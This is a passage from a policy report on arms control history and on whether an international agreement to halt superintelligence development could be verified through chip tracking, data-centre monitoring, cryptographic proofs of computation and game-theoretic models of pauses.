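Competition soon moved to cruisers. The Washington Naval Treaty limited each one to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, and navies responded by building many cruisers of that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on a limit because the United States wanted a few large cruisers and Britain wanted many small ones. The London treaty of 1930 limited the number, but only for Britain, the United States and Japan.

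Designers then looked for gaps in the new rules. The London treaty classed cruisers as heavy or light by the size of their guns. Japan built four large "light" cruisers with fifteen 6-inch guns each, and replaced the guns with 8-inch ones after the treaty lapsed. The treaty also exempted most ships under 600 tons. Japan put so many weapons on one of these, the *Tomozuru*, that it capsized in a storm in 1934 and most of its crew died.

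Despite these evasions, the treaties restrained the most expensive part of the competition, because cruisers cost much less than battleships and could not replace them in a major battle. But a limit on one type of weapon gives rivals a reason to spend more on types it doesn't cover.

Katō Tomosaburō, the admiral who led Japan's delegation in 1921, accepted an inferior naval ratio because he thought Japan would fall even further behind in an open race against American industry. Many other officers thought the ratio humiliating and dangerous. In 1930 Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi pushed the London treaty through over the objections of the navy's general staff. A nationalist shot him that November, and he died the following year. After the army seized Manchuria in 1931, civilian politicians steadily lost control of military policy.

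Any party could end the Washington treaty from the last day of 1936 by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934. It demanded naval equality with Britain and the United States, and walked out of a new conference in January 1936 when they refused. In November 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the treaty's limit.

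Japan left the treaty in an orderly way. Its battleship *Yamato* did not enter service until December 1941, seven years after Japan had given notice, so the other navies had time to respond. Finke considers the treaty a relative success. It ended because the Japanese government that thought restraint served the country's interests could not bind the officers and ministers who later took over.

### The American and Russian arms treaties

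The United States and the Soviet Union built a much more elaborate system of restraint. It began in 1972 with the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against long-range missiles. Each side could defend two sites, later one, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The reason for the limits was that a side able to shoot down most of the missiles fired in retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and the other would build more missiles to get through. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, so both countries fitted missiles with several warheads, much as navies had turned to cruisers.

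The United States and the Soviet Union went further in 1987 with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, all within three years. Inspectors first visited every declared site, 31 American and 133 Soviet. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Treaty Mission*, they had 24 hours to count what was there. They also watched the missiles being destroyed, made short-notice visits, and continuously monitored one factory in each country.

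Over 13 years under the INF Treaty, American inspectors made 851 inspections, and the Soviet Union and its successors made 540. Disarmament Diplomacy's *INF Treaty Inspection Regime Successfully Concluded* (2001) reports that both governments praised the system when it ended. During the Cold War, many people thought Soviet secrecy would rule out such inspections, so the treaty is strong evidence that a closed state can accept them when its leaders want an agreement.

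The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, applied similar checks to long-range weapons. It limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Strategic Arms Control After START*. It expired in 2009. New START, which took effect in 2011, lowered the limits to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads.

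New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working* records that by about 2020 the two sides had made 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications about their forces. The rules were detailed enough to specify that inspectors could bring flashlights and two rolls of adhesive tape, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026). But some checks were weaker than before. American inspectors no longer kept a permanent watch on Russia's missile factory at Votkinsk. Instead, Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*.

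### How the system came apart

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. President Bush argued that it "hinders our government's ability to develop ways to protect our people" from terrorists and hostile smaller states, and that the collapse of the Soviet Union had made it outdated. He did not accuse Russia of cheating. Russia then abandoned START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads but had never taken effect, as Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026) recounts.

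The INF Treaty's ban was permanent, but its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States withdrew in August 2019, citing the Russian missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build such weapons. Continuing the inspections might not have prevented the dispute, because the permanent inspectors at Votkinsk monitored a ballistic missile factory, and a different company designed the cruise missile.

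Inspections under the New START treaty ended before its limits did. The United States and Russia stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, the year it invaded Ukraine. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine and "other hostile actions of the west", according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that he said Russia would return only if that support ended and Britain and France joined arms control talks, but would keep to the limits in the meantime.

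The State Department could no longer confirm that Russia was complying. In January 2025 it reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but it had "high confidence" that there was no large violation. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* says this judgement was based on satellites and other intelligence. These can reveal a large build-up without anyone visiting a base, but they leave doubt about small numbers of warheads inside missiles.

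In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limited the two largest nuclear arsenals. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that American officials objected to Russia's advantage in short-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not cover, and to the growth of China's arsenal. RFE/RL (2026), an American-funded broadcaster, quoted one of them, Thomas DiNanno, as saying that a treaty "with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate". A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said his country would observe the old limits as long as the United States did.

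US-Russian arms control talks had not begun by late September, when a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp (2026), in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. In August, a source had told a Russian newspaper that Moscow saw no point in further proposals, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). In November, Trump, Putin and President Xi of China met in Shenzhen, declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks.

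The United States and Russia could both expand their deployed nuclear forces fairly quickly by taking warheads out of storage. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load bombers within days or weeks and add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines over many months. Russia could add about 400 to its land-based missiles. If both used all their spare capacity, their deployed arsenals could nearly double, though the Federation thinks this highly unlikely.

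The loss of inspections may encourage an increase in nuclear weapons even if neither side wants one. Michael Elliott, who represented the US military in the New START negotiations, told CFR that intelligence estimates will widen from narrow figures to a range of possibilities. Commanders who have to prepare for the top of that range will probably ask for more weapons.

A new treaty also faces a participation problem. According to NTI, the Pentagon estimates that China has a little over 600 warheads and will have 1,000 by 2030. China refuses to negotiate limits while its arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. But if the United States wants any number more than Russia so that it can deter China as well, and Russia insists on as many as the United States, no pair of limits can satisfy both. China could not resolve this just by accepting a limit of its own. Either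 the United States would have to settle for equality with Russia, or Russia would have to accept fewer warheads than the United States.

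## What separates the agreements that worked from those that did not?

Comparing a few famous treaties cannot show which features make an agreement work, because the treaties differ in too many ways at once. Studies that pool many treaties can provide better evidence, though they have problems of their own.

### Studies of many treaties

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies that measured what treaties achieved, and pooled the results of 82 of them. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the studies cover 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

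Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average, and some may have done harm. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that child labour rose and human rights practices worsened in countries that joined the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. They suggest that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

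Treaties outside trade and finance did better if they had enforcement provisions, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules made no measurable difference. Treaties also tended to achieve less when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because negotiators weakened the terms until everyone could accept them.

The evidence is not quite strong enough to support Poirier and Hoffman's conclusion that future treaties in these other fields are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. States that already intend to comply may accept penalties more readily because they have little to fear from them, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. But negotiators may also insist on penalties where the temptation to cheat is greatest, which would have the opposite effect. An average can also hide a success like the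 Montreal Protocol. And the review covered only treaties with more than two parties, so it left out the American and Russian arms treaties, which are the closest precedents for an AI agreement between two great powers.

### Promises that cost nothing

High compliance with a treaty may only mean that states promised what they would have done anyway, as the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that most states keep most of their treaty promises, even though few treaties carry serious penalties, and had inferred that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom proposed judging a treaty instead by its depth, meaning how far it moves states from the course they would otherwise have taken.

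Suppose 20 countries agree to limit their emissions to 100 each. If 18 of them had planned to emit 90 and two had planned to emit 110, full compliance would cut total emissions by only 20. A limit of 60 would cut them by at least 300, even if half the countries ignored it.

A deeper treaty creates a stronger temptation to cheat, so it needs larger penalties. The success of shallow treaties without penalties is therefore weak evidence that deep ones could work without them.

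Measuring a treaty's depth requires knowing what states would have done without it. The Washington Naval Treaty was fairly deep, since navies scrapped battleships they were already building. The Chemical Weapons Convention was shallower for the United States, which had already decided to destroy much of its stockpile.

Some sceptics think rivals never make deep agreements about weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, dismisses the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to overturn it, so they have no common aim.

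The INF Treaty seems to count against the view that states give up only weapons they don't consider critical, because the two superpowers destroyed a whole class of missiles under it. A sceptic could answer that neither side considered those missiles critical, since other weapons could reach the same targets. But if a state's willingness to give up a weapon is enough to show that the weapon wasn't critical, no treaty could ever count against the sceptics' view.

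### What inspectors learn

States usually refuse unrestricted inspections, even though these could remove a rival's fear of cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain that inspectors who check a military base for banned weapons also learn where it is vulnerable. Inspections must therefore reveal enough to catch a cheat, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

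To illustrate their formulas, suppose two states are dividing a stream of benefits worth 10 in total. If they fight now, the monitoring state gets 6, its rival gets 3, and the fighting destroys 1. The rival can try to arm in secret, at a cost of 0.1 and with a 20 per cent chance of success each year. If it succeeds, it can expect 8 from fighting instead of 3. Both states value next year's benefits at 0.9 times this year's.

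The monitoring state can offer its rival at most 1 for complying, because that is all peace saves. The rival loses this reward if it succeeds in arming, which everyone will notice, or if it fails but is caught trying. If τ is the chance of catching a failed attempt, the rival will comply as long as

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 1 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 3) − 0.1

so τ must be at least 0.86. If success were worth 7 instead of 8, a τ of 0.61 would be enough.

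If spies and satellites can provide enough monitoring without the rival's help, the two states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise inspectors must provide the rest. But if inspections raised the monitoring state's expected payoff from 6 to more than about 6.1 in the event of a fight, no division of the benefits would keep both states in the deal.

If inspections revealed nothing else of military value, a deal would always be possible in Coe and Vaynman's model, even over a decisive weapon. But the model assumes that a state can make only modest progress before its rival can respond. That assumption may not hold for AI systems that improve very quickly.

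Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. Between the world wars, governments could limit battleships without inspections, but limits on armies and air forces would have required them, since a country could quickly call up conscripts or switch commercial aircraft factories to military production. Britain resisted inspections, partly because they would have revealed its military weakness, which the head of its navy ministry called "the bareness of the cupboard". France might then have stopped trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

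In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting INF inspectors go anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept this on its own territory. The two sides later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a Soviet factory that could identify banned missiles without revealing the designs of other missiles.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons.

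The naval and INF cases are good evidence for the theory, because the same governments accepted some forms of checking and rejected others. Coe and Vaynman's claim that the 2003 Iraq War would not have happened without this trade-off is weaker, since Washington might have wanted Saddam gone even if he had proved he was disarmed. Officials who oppose a treaty for other reasons can also use secrecy as an excuse. Weisiger (2024) points out in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that adversaries need a reason to negotiate before it matters how they would check an agreement.

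Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty they can accept. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) gives the example of the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a full ban would have needed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, and both numbers were political judgements. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

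### Telling military from civilian use

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley applies to AI, argue that a deal is hardest to reach when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread in the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need closer access to tell similar uses apart, and when the technology is widespread, that access exposes many unrelated secrets.

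Biotechnology is hard to inspect because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspections may expose a factory's valuable trade secrets. Civilian and military nuclear plants also look alike, but they are fairly isolated from the rest of the economy, so inspectors can visit them without learning much about a country's other forces. Satellites became harder to control in the 1970s, as their military and commercial uses grew and spacecraft became able to dock with one another. A craft that can repair a satellite can also disable it. Three rounds of American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

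These features can change. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles, but by 1972 they had agreed to limit missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. The Soviet Union had also begun putting its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets still used open launch pads, which helped distinguish the two. Hatz reports a related proposal by Hickey to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart, so that an agreement would be easier to check.

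### The cases compared

The table sets advanced AI beside the earlier cases. Its last row assumes an agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

| Agreement | Parties | Value of what it forbids | Ease of checking | Substitutes or compensation | Penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Every country | Low once substitutes existed | Fairly easy, but one violation lasted six years | New chemicals; a fund for poorer countries | Trade limits | Large success |
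| Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 190 | Very high for some | Hard, but possible with inspectors | Civilian nuclear help; alliances | Sanctions, sometimes force | Mostly held |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Low for great powers, higher for some others | Easy for large declared stocks, hard for small ones | Other weapons | Loss of voting rights | Declared stocks destroyed; some use continued |
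| Norms on cloning and heritable gene editing | No worldwide treaty | Low at present | Hard | Embryo testing | National laws; loss of career | Mostly held |
| Baruch Plan | Never adopted | Very high | Easier under international ownership | Shared nuclear energy | Punishment without a veto | Rejected |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 189 | Disputed | Very hard | Few | Complaint to the Security Council | Large Soviet violation |
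| Naval treaties | Three to five | High | Easy to count ships, harder to weigh them | Other types of ship | Rivals could build again | Held for about 14 years |
| INF Treaty | Two at first | Moderate | Good with inspections | Other missiles | Withdrawal by the other side | Held for decades, then ended |
| New START | Two | High | Good with satellites and inspections | Large remaining arsenals | Withdrawal by the other side | Mostly held, then expired |
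| Halt to superintelligence | Two at first, more later | Possibly very high | Moderate for large projects, hard for small ones | Weaker AI; shared benefits | None yet | Not agreed |

No single column in the table explains which agreements worked. The Montreal Protocol succeeded with every country as a member, and the naval treaties collapsed even though violations were easy to see. The table is useful for finding possible explanations, but it has too few cases, which differ in too many ways, to test them.

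Great powers have usually accepted limits on the weapons they valued most only when they could keep some of them. The naval treaties left them large fleets, and New START left them enough warheads to destroy each other. The Baruch Plan would eventually have left them with none. Coe and Vaynman's theory helps explain this, because a few hidden weapons matter much less to a state that still has hundreds than to one that has none. A limit on the pace of AI development might therefore be easier to agree on than a complete halt, as long as a small violation would not be decisive.

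The table also leaves out the interest rivals can share in holding others back. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States and China might likewise cooperate to keep superintelligence from others, though this could make it harder to persuade those others to join.

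### Disputes over the AI row

If the United States and China were the only countries close to building superintelligence, an agreement could begin with those two. But Daley notes that it would also depend on other countries that host advanced chips and cloud services. Dasdan thinks AI's low barriers to entry make an agreement even harder.

The value of superintelligence is the most uncertain entry, because nobody has built it. Daley argues that a country expecting its lead to become permanent would have no reason to accept monitoring, while two countries that both doubted a lead would last might want to avoid surprises. A government that seriously feared losing control of superintelligence would also give up less by holding back.

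Dasdan considers verification impossible, while Daley places AI between missile silos and biotechnology in how hard it is to verify. Training a leading AI system is fairly visible because it takes thousands of chips and a great deal of power. However, businesses, scientists, spies and the armed forces may use the same chips, so a close inspection could reveal much more than whether a state was keeping its promise. Hatz reports that Baker is more optimistic and thinks the problems could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors have managed, if checks focus on chips and governments prepare the methods in advance.

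Dasdan also claims that AI has no substitutes. This is too strong if an agreement forbids only superintelligence, since countries could keep using less powerful systems. But some of the promised benefits, such as rapid medical progress, might depend on the systems they gave up. Hatz describes a proposal by O'Keefe called "Chips for Peace", under which member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits, and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out. These measures resemble the payments and trade limits that helped the Montreal Protocol.

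No penalties exist yet, because there is no agreement. Trade restrictions might deter a country that expects to remain dependent on others, but not one that expects superintelligence to make it dominant before the restrictions take effect.

### Learning from nuclear history

Hatz's review covers 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison say nuclear weapons are a narrow class of weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies lead AI's development, and the technology changes faster than international institutions can respond. Software is harder to monitor than uranium. Governments also lack a shared view of the danger, while the bombing of Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb could do.

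Controlling chips instead of software would make the nuclear analogy closer, but not exact. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Someone could also release a trained AI model for others to copy, which has no nuclear equivalent.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It provides strategic concepts, such as the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues that rival states could deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Past failures can serve as warnings. Ambitious ideas for AI are also easier to defend because governments once seriously discussed an equally ambitious one, international ownership of atomic energy.

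This is a reasonable defence, but the review's selection of works is tilted towards it. Hatz included only works that used nuclear history to offer insights for AI, and left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, so people who thought the comparison useless were less likely to appear. Ambitious precedents can also encourage a race. The Manhattan Project, for example, has inspired calls for a similar government effort to build advanced AI.

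The historical evidence is limited. Hatz notes Zaidi and Dafoe's concern that there is only one nuclear case and that its records may be biased. Hatz also notes Ord's point that nobody can rerun history to see what else might have happened. Lessons about how rivals behave seem more likely to carry over to AI than inspection methods designed for uranium. For example, Ord infers from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that a leading AI project would lose its key ideas to rivals and have little time to work on safety before they caught up.

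## Could a state check that a rival is holding back its AI development?

Progress in AI depends mainly on compute (the chips that do the calculations), algorithms and data. Anyone can copy an algorithm, a data set or a trained model without leaving a visible trace. But training a leading AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals for checking an AI agreement begin by counting them.

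Very few companies can make leading AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the fast memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A factory for leading AI chips would currently be too large and complex to build in secret.

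The table lists the main ways a state could check on a rival.

| Check | What it can detect | What the inspecting state learns | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production and sales records | Chips that go missing between factory and buyer | Customers and quantities | Partly in use for export controls |
| Location and inventory checks | Chips that have left their declared site | Where the chips are | Serial-number checks in use; signal timing is a prototype |
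| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared data centres | Size and position of a site | In use, mostly for large sites |
| Visits to data centres | False inventories | Layout and equipment, perhaps more | In use for export controls |
| Proofs of what a chip did | Forbidden work in a declared data centre | Ideally, only whether the owner kept the rules | Some parts exist, but no complete system |
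| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Whatever people disclose | Could start soon; used in other fields |

### Following the chips

Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them through sellers to a data centre. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* how an auditor could take a random sample of exported chips and compare contracts, shipping documents and warehouse records. They rate this method as unintrusive but not very effective, because sellers can forge documents and buyers can hide behind shell companies. The trail can also be long, since a few large distributors supply many small resellers around the world.

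The research organisation Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. They think further work could account for all but about a million. That would still be enough to fill a hundred data centres with 10,000 chips each.

Avellar and Grunewald write about American export controls, which one government imposes on others. An agreement between the United States and China would be harder to check in this way, because China would have to open its own chipmakers' records to foreign inspectors.

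Once a chip reaches a data centre, other states need to know that it stays there. Inspectors can visit and compare serial numbers, or they could pick chips at random from a register and ask the owner to send them to a nearby embassy within a day or two. If the owner had secretly moved 5 per cent of its chips elsewhere, a request for 60 would include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time. Nobody yet uses this method for export controls, and it would not help with chips that were never on the register.

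A less disruptive method measures how long a chip takes to reply to a signal from a server at a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip also uses a secret key to prove its identity. Engineers have built a basic version for Nvidia's H100 chips, and Nvidia is developing its own. Avellar and Grunewald report estimated costs of less than $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The inspecting state learns little except the chip's location. But a determined owner could distort the timings, and the method cannot detect chips that disappear before anyone installs them.

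### Finding and visiting data centres

States can look for large data centres from space without asking permission. A site with 10,000 H100s, or newer chips of equal power, uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 can fit inside a 12-metre container. In one test, software searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

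Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Researchers estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, which is few enough to examine individually. Between 10,000 and 30,000 use more than 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a state concealing a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult to hide.

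Visits provide better evidence than satellites, but they cost more and reveal more of the host's secrets. They can also fail if the host deceives the inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and alleged that the scheme used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. Live video is cheaper than a visit, but AI can now fake it convincingly. Avellar and Grunewald recommend using cheap checks continuously and saving visits for risky cases, which would also limit how much inspectors learn about a rival's other secrets.

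### Proving what a chip did

A complete inventory of chips would not show how their owners use them. The same chips can run an existing model for customers, which an agreement might allow, or train a more powerful one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford, describes how a state could prove that it was following the rules without handing over its models and data.

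For each job, the data centre would produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the code and data. The string does not reveal the code or data, but anyone who later receives them can check that they match it. The rival would keep these strings and later choose some jobs to examine. The owner would then send the code and data for those jobs in encrypted form to a neutral data centre that the two states had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm the match, test whether the job broke the rules and report only the result.

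A data centre's owner might leave a job out of its declaration. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest comparing the declared work with physical measurements such as power use. If sensors showed that a data centre had done 100 hours of full-speed work but its owner declared 80, the owner would have to explain the other 20. Inspectors could also attach devices to the cables between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes recording the traffic on a data centre's link to the outside world, so inspectors would not need to monitor each chip.

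Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features, which keep data hidden from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. These features could produce the commitments, but a rival would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. New chip features would take years to spread, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues see more promise in separate devices that both states could inspect or make together using older technology. They think several months of focused work might be enough to design and install such devices.

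Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They think states will probably be able to get around both the built-in features and the separate devices until researchers make substantial progress on unsolved problems. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, but their caution on this point seems justified because engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

### Asking the people involved

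Whistleblower schemes and interviews need little new technology and could expose a project that satellites had missed. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. The US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff.

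Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance leading AI systems, which is few enough for other states to notice if many of them joined a secret project. A government could oversee interviews with its own researchers to prevent misconduct by the interviewer, but its presence might frighten the researchers into silence.

Evidence from insiders can arrive slowly. Vladimir Pasechnik, an insider in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected 17 years after the ban on such weapons opened for signature. An agreement that protected whistleblowers might bring evidence out sooner, but a secret AI project could involve far fewer people than the Soviet programme did, especially if AI systems did most of the research.

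### Better algorithms and fixed limits

Many proposals limit the compute, or number of calculations, that developers may use to train a model. Such a limit weakens over time as researchers find ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the parties would have to cut the limit to a ninth of its original level after two years, and to a twenty-seventh after three, to keep capability from rising.

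Estimates of the real rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At eight months, a fixed compute limit would permit eight times as much effective training after two years, and the range would give about three to 28 times. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, which would give 16 times after two years. These figures all predate 2026, and progress could speed up if AI systems take over more of the research.

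An average rate may also overstate the problem for small projects. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), cited by Scher, found that the benefit of several of the most important improvements depends on the scale of training. If an improvement works best in very large training runs, a developer that must stay below a low limit gains less from it.

Falling compute needs also make violations harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach this limit in roughly three days, and 100 would reach it in roughly ten months. If the parties later cut the limit to a ninth of that level, 100 H100s would reach it in about a month. Satellites can probably find a site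 with 10,000 H100s but not one with 100. The draft treaty would therefore require any group of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, to be in a monitored facility, which makes the agreement depend heavily on tracking chips.

The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms, and compliance with that would be even harder to check. Scher reports a study which found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to create about half of the innovations behind two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at larger scales, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to find out which ones worked. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but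 calls this figure speculative.

### A pause with a clock

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. Gan (2026) argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* that the time available for detection also shrinks during a pause if countries keep adding compute.

In the model, two countries stop developing more capable AI when the leader is six months ahead. If the follower secretly restarts, it advances by doing its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. At first, 81 per cent of its progress comes from learning from the leader, but that share falls as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader.

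Both countries' compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a follower that waits before cheating starts from the same capability but with more chips. After a year of the pause it would need 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years 5.7 months. An inspection system that takes ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

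Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it catches up before its rival finds out. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts too, and both end up with 1. If the chance of timely detection is p, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2 − 2.2p. Once p reaches 0.32, this is no better than the 2.5 from complying.

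More frequent detection costs more. If inspections would uncover a cheat at an average rate of m times a month, each country pays 27m. Pausing is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the chance of detecting a cheat within w months is

1 − e^(−0.056w)

This reaches 32 per cent when w is about 6.9. After 18.9 months of the pause, the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, so enough monitoring would cost more than the pause was worth. The agreement could no longer hold, even though the capability gap had not changed.

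| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for cheating to succeed |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cannot hold at all |
| Responding takes two months after detection | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
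| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research | Cannot hold at all |

The last row matters because closely matched rivals have the most reason to want an agreement. Even at the start, the follower could catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but only for a short time.

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, and the dates are sensitive to them. The AI Futures Project, whose scenario supplies some of the model's other numbers, puts the chance of catastrophe in an unrestrained race at 75 per cent. With the scenario's risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. Safety research during the pause would gradually make the threat credible, and the agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

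The test for deterrence is also weak. In the model, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection may be enough to discourage cheating, but 68 per cent of attempts would still succeed. Raising the chance of detection to 90 per cent at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from pausing. This figure excludes any harm from secrets revealed by inspections, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

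The general mechanism is more convincing than the dates. It also suggests a remedy: since the follower's catch-up time shrinks as compute grows, the agreement could freeze the amount of compute as well. Two years later, the follower would still need 12 months to catch up, unless better algorithms helped it. Two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap chip production.

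### Can anyone verify an AI agreement?

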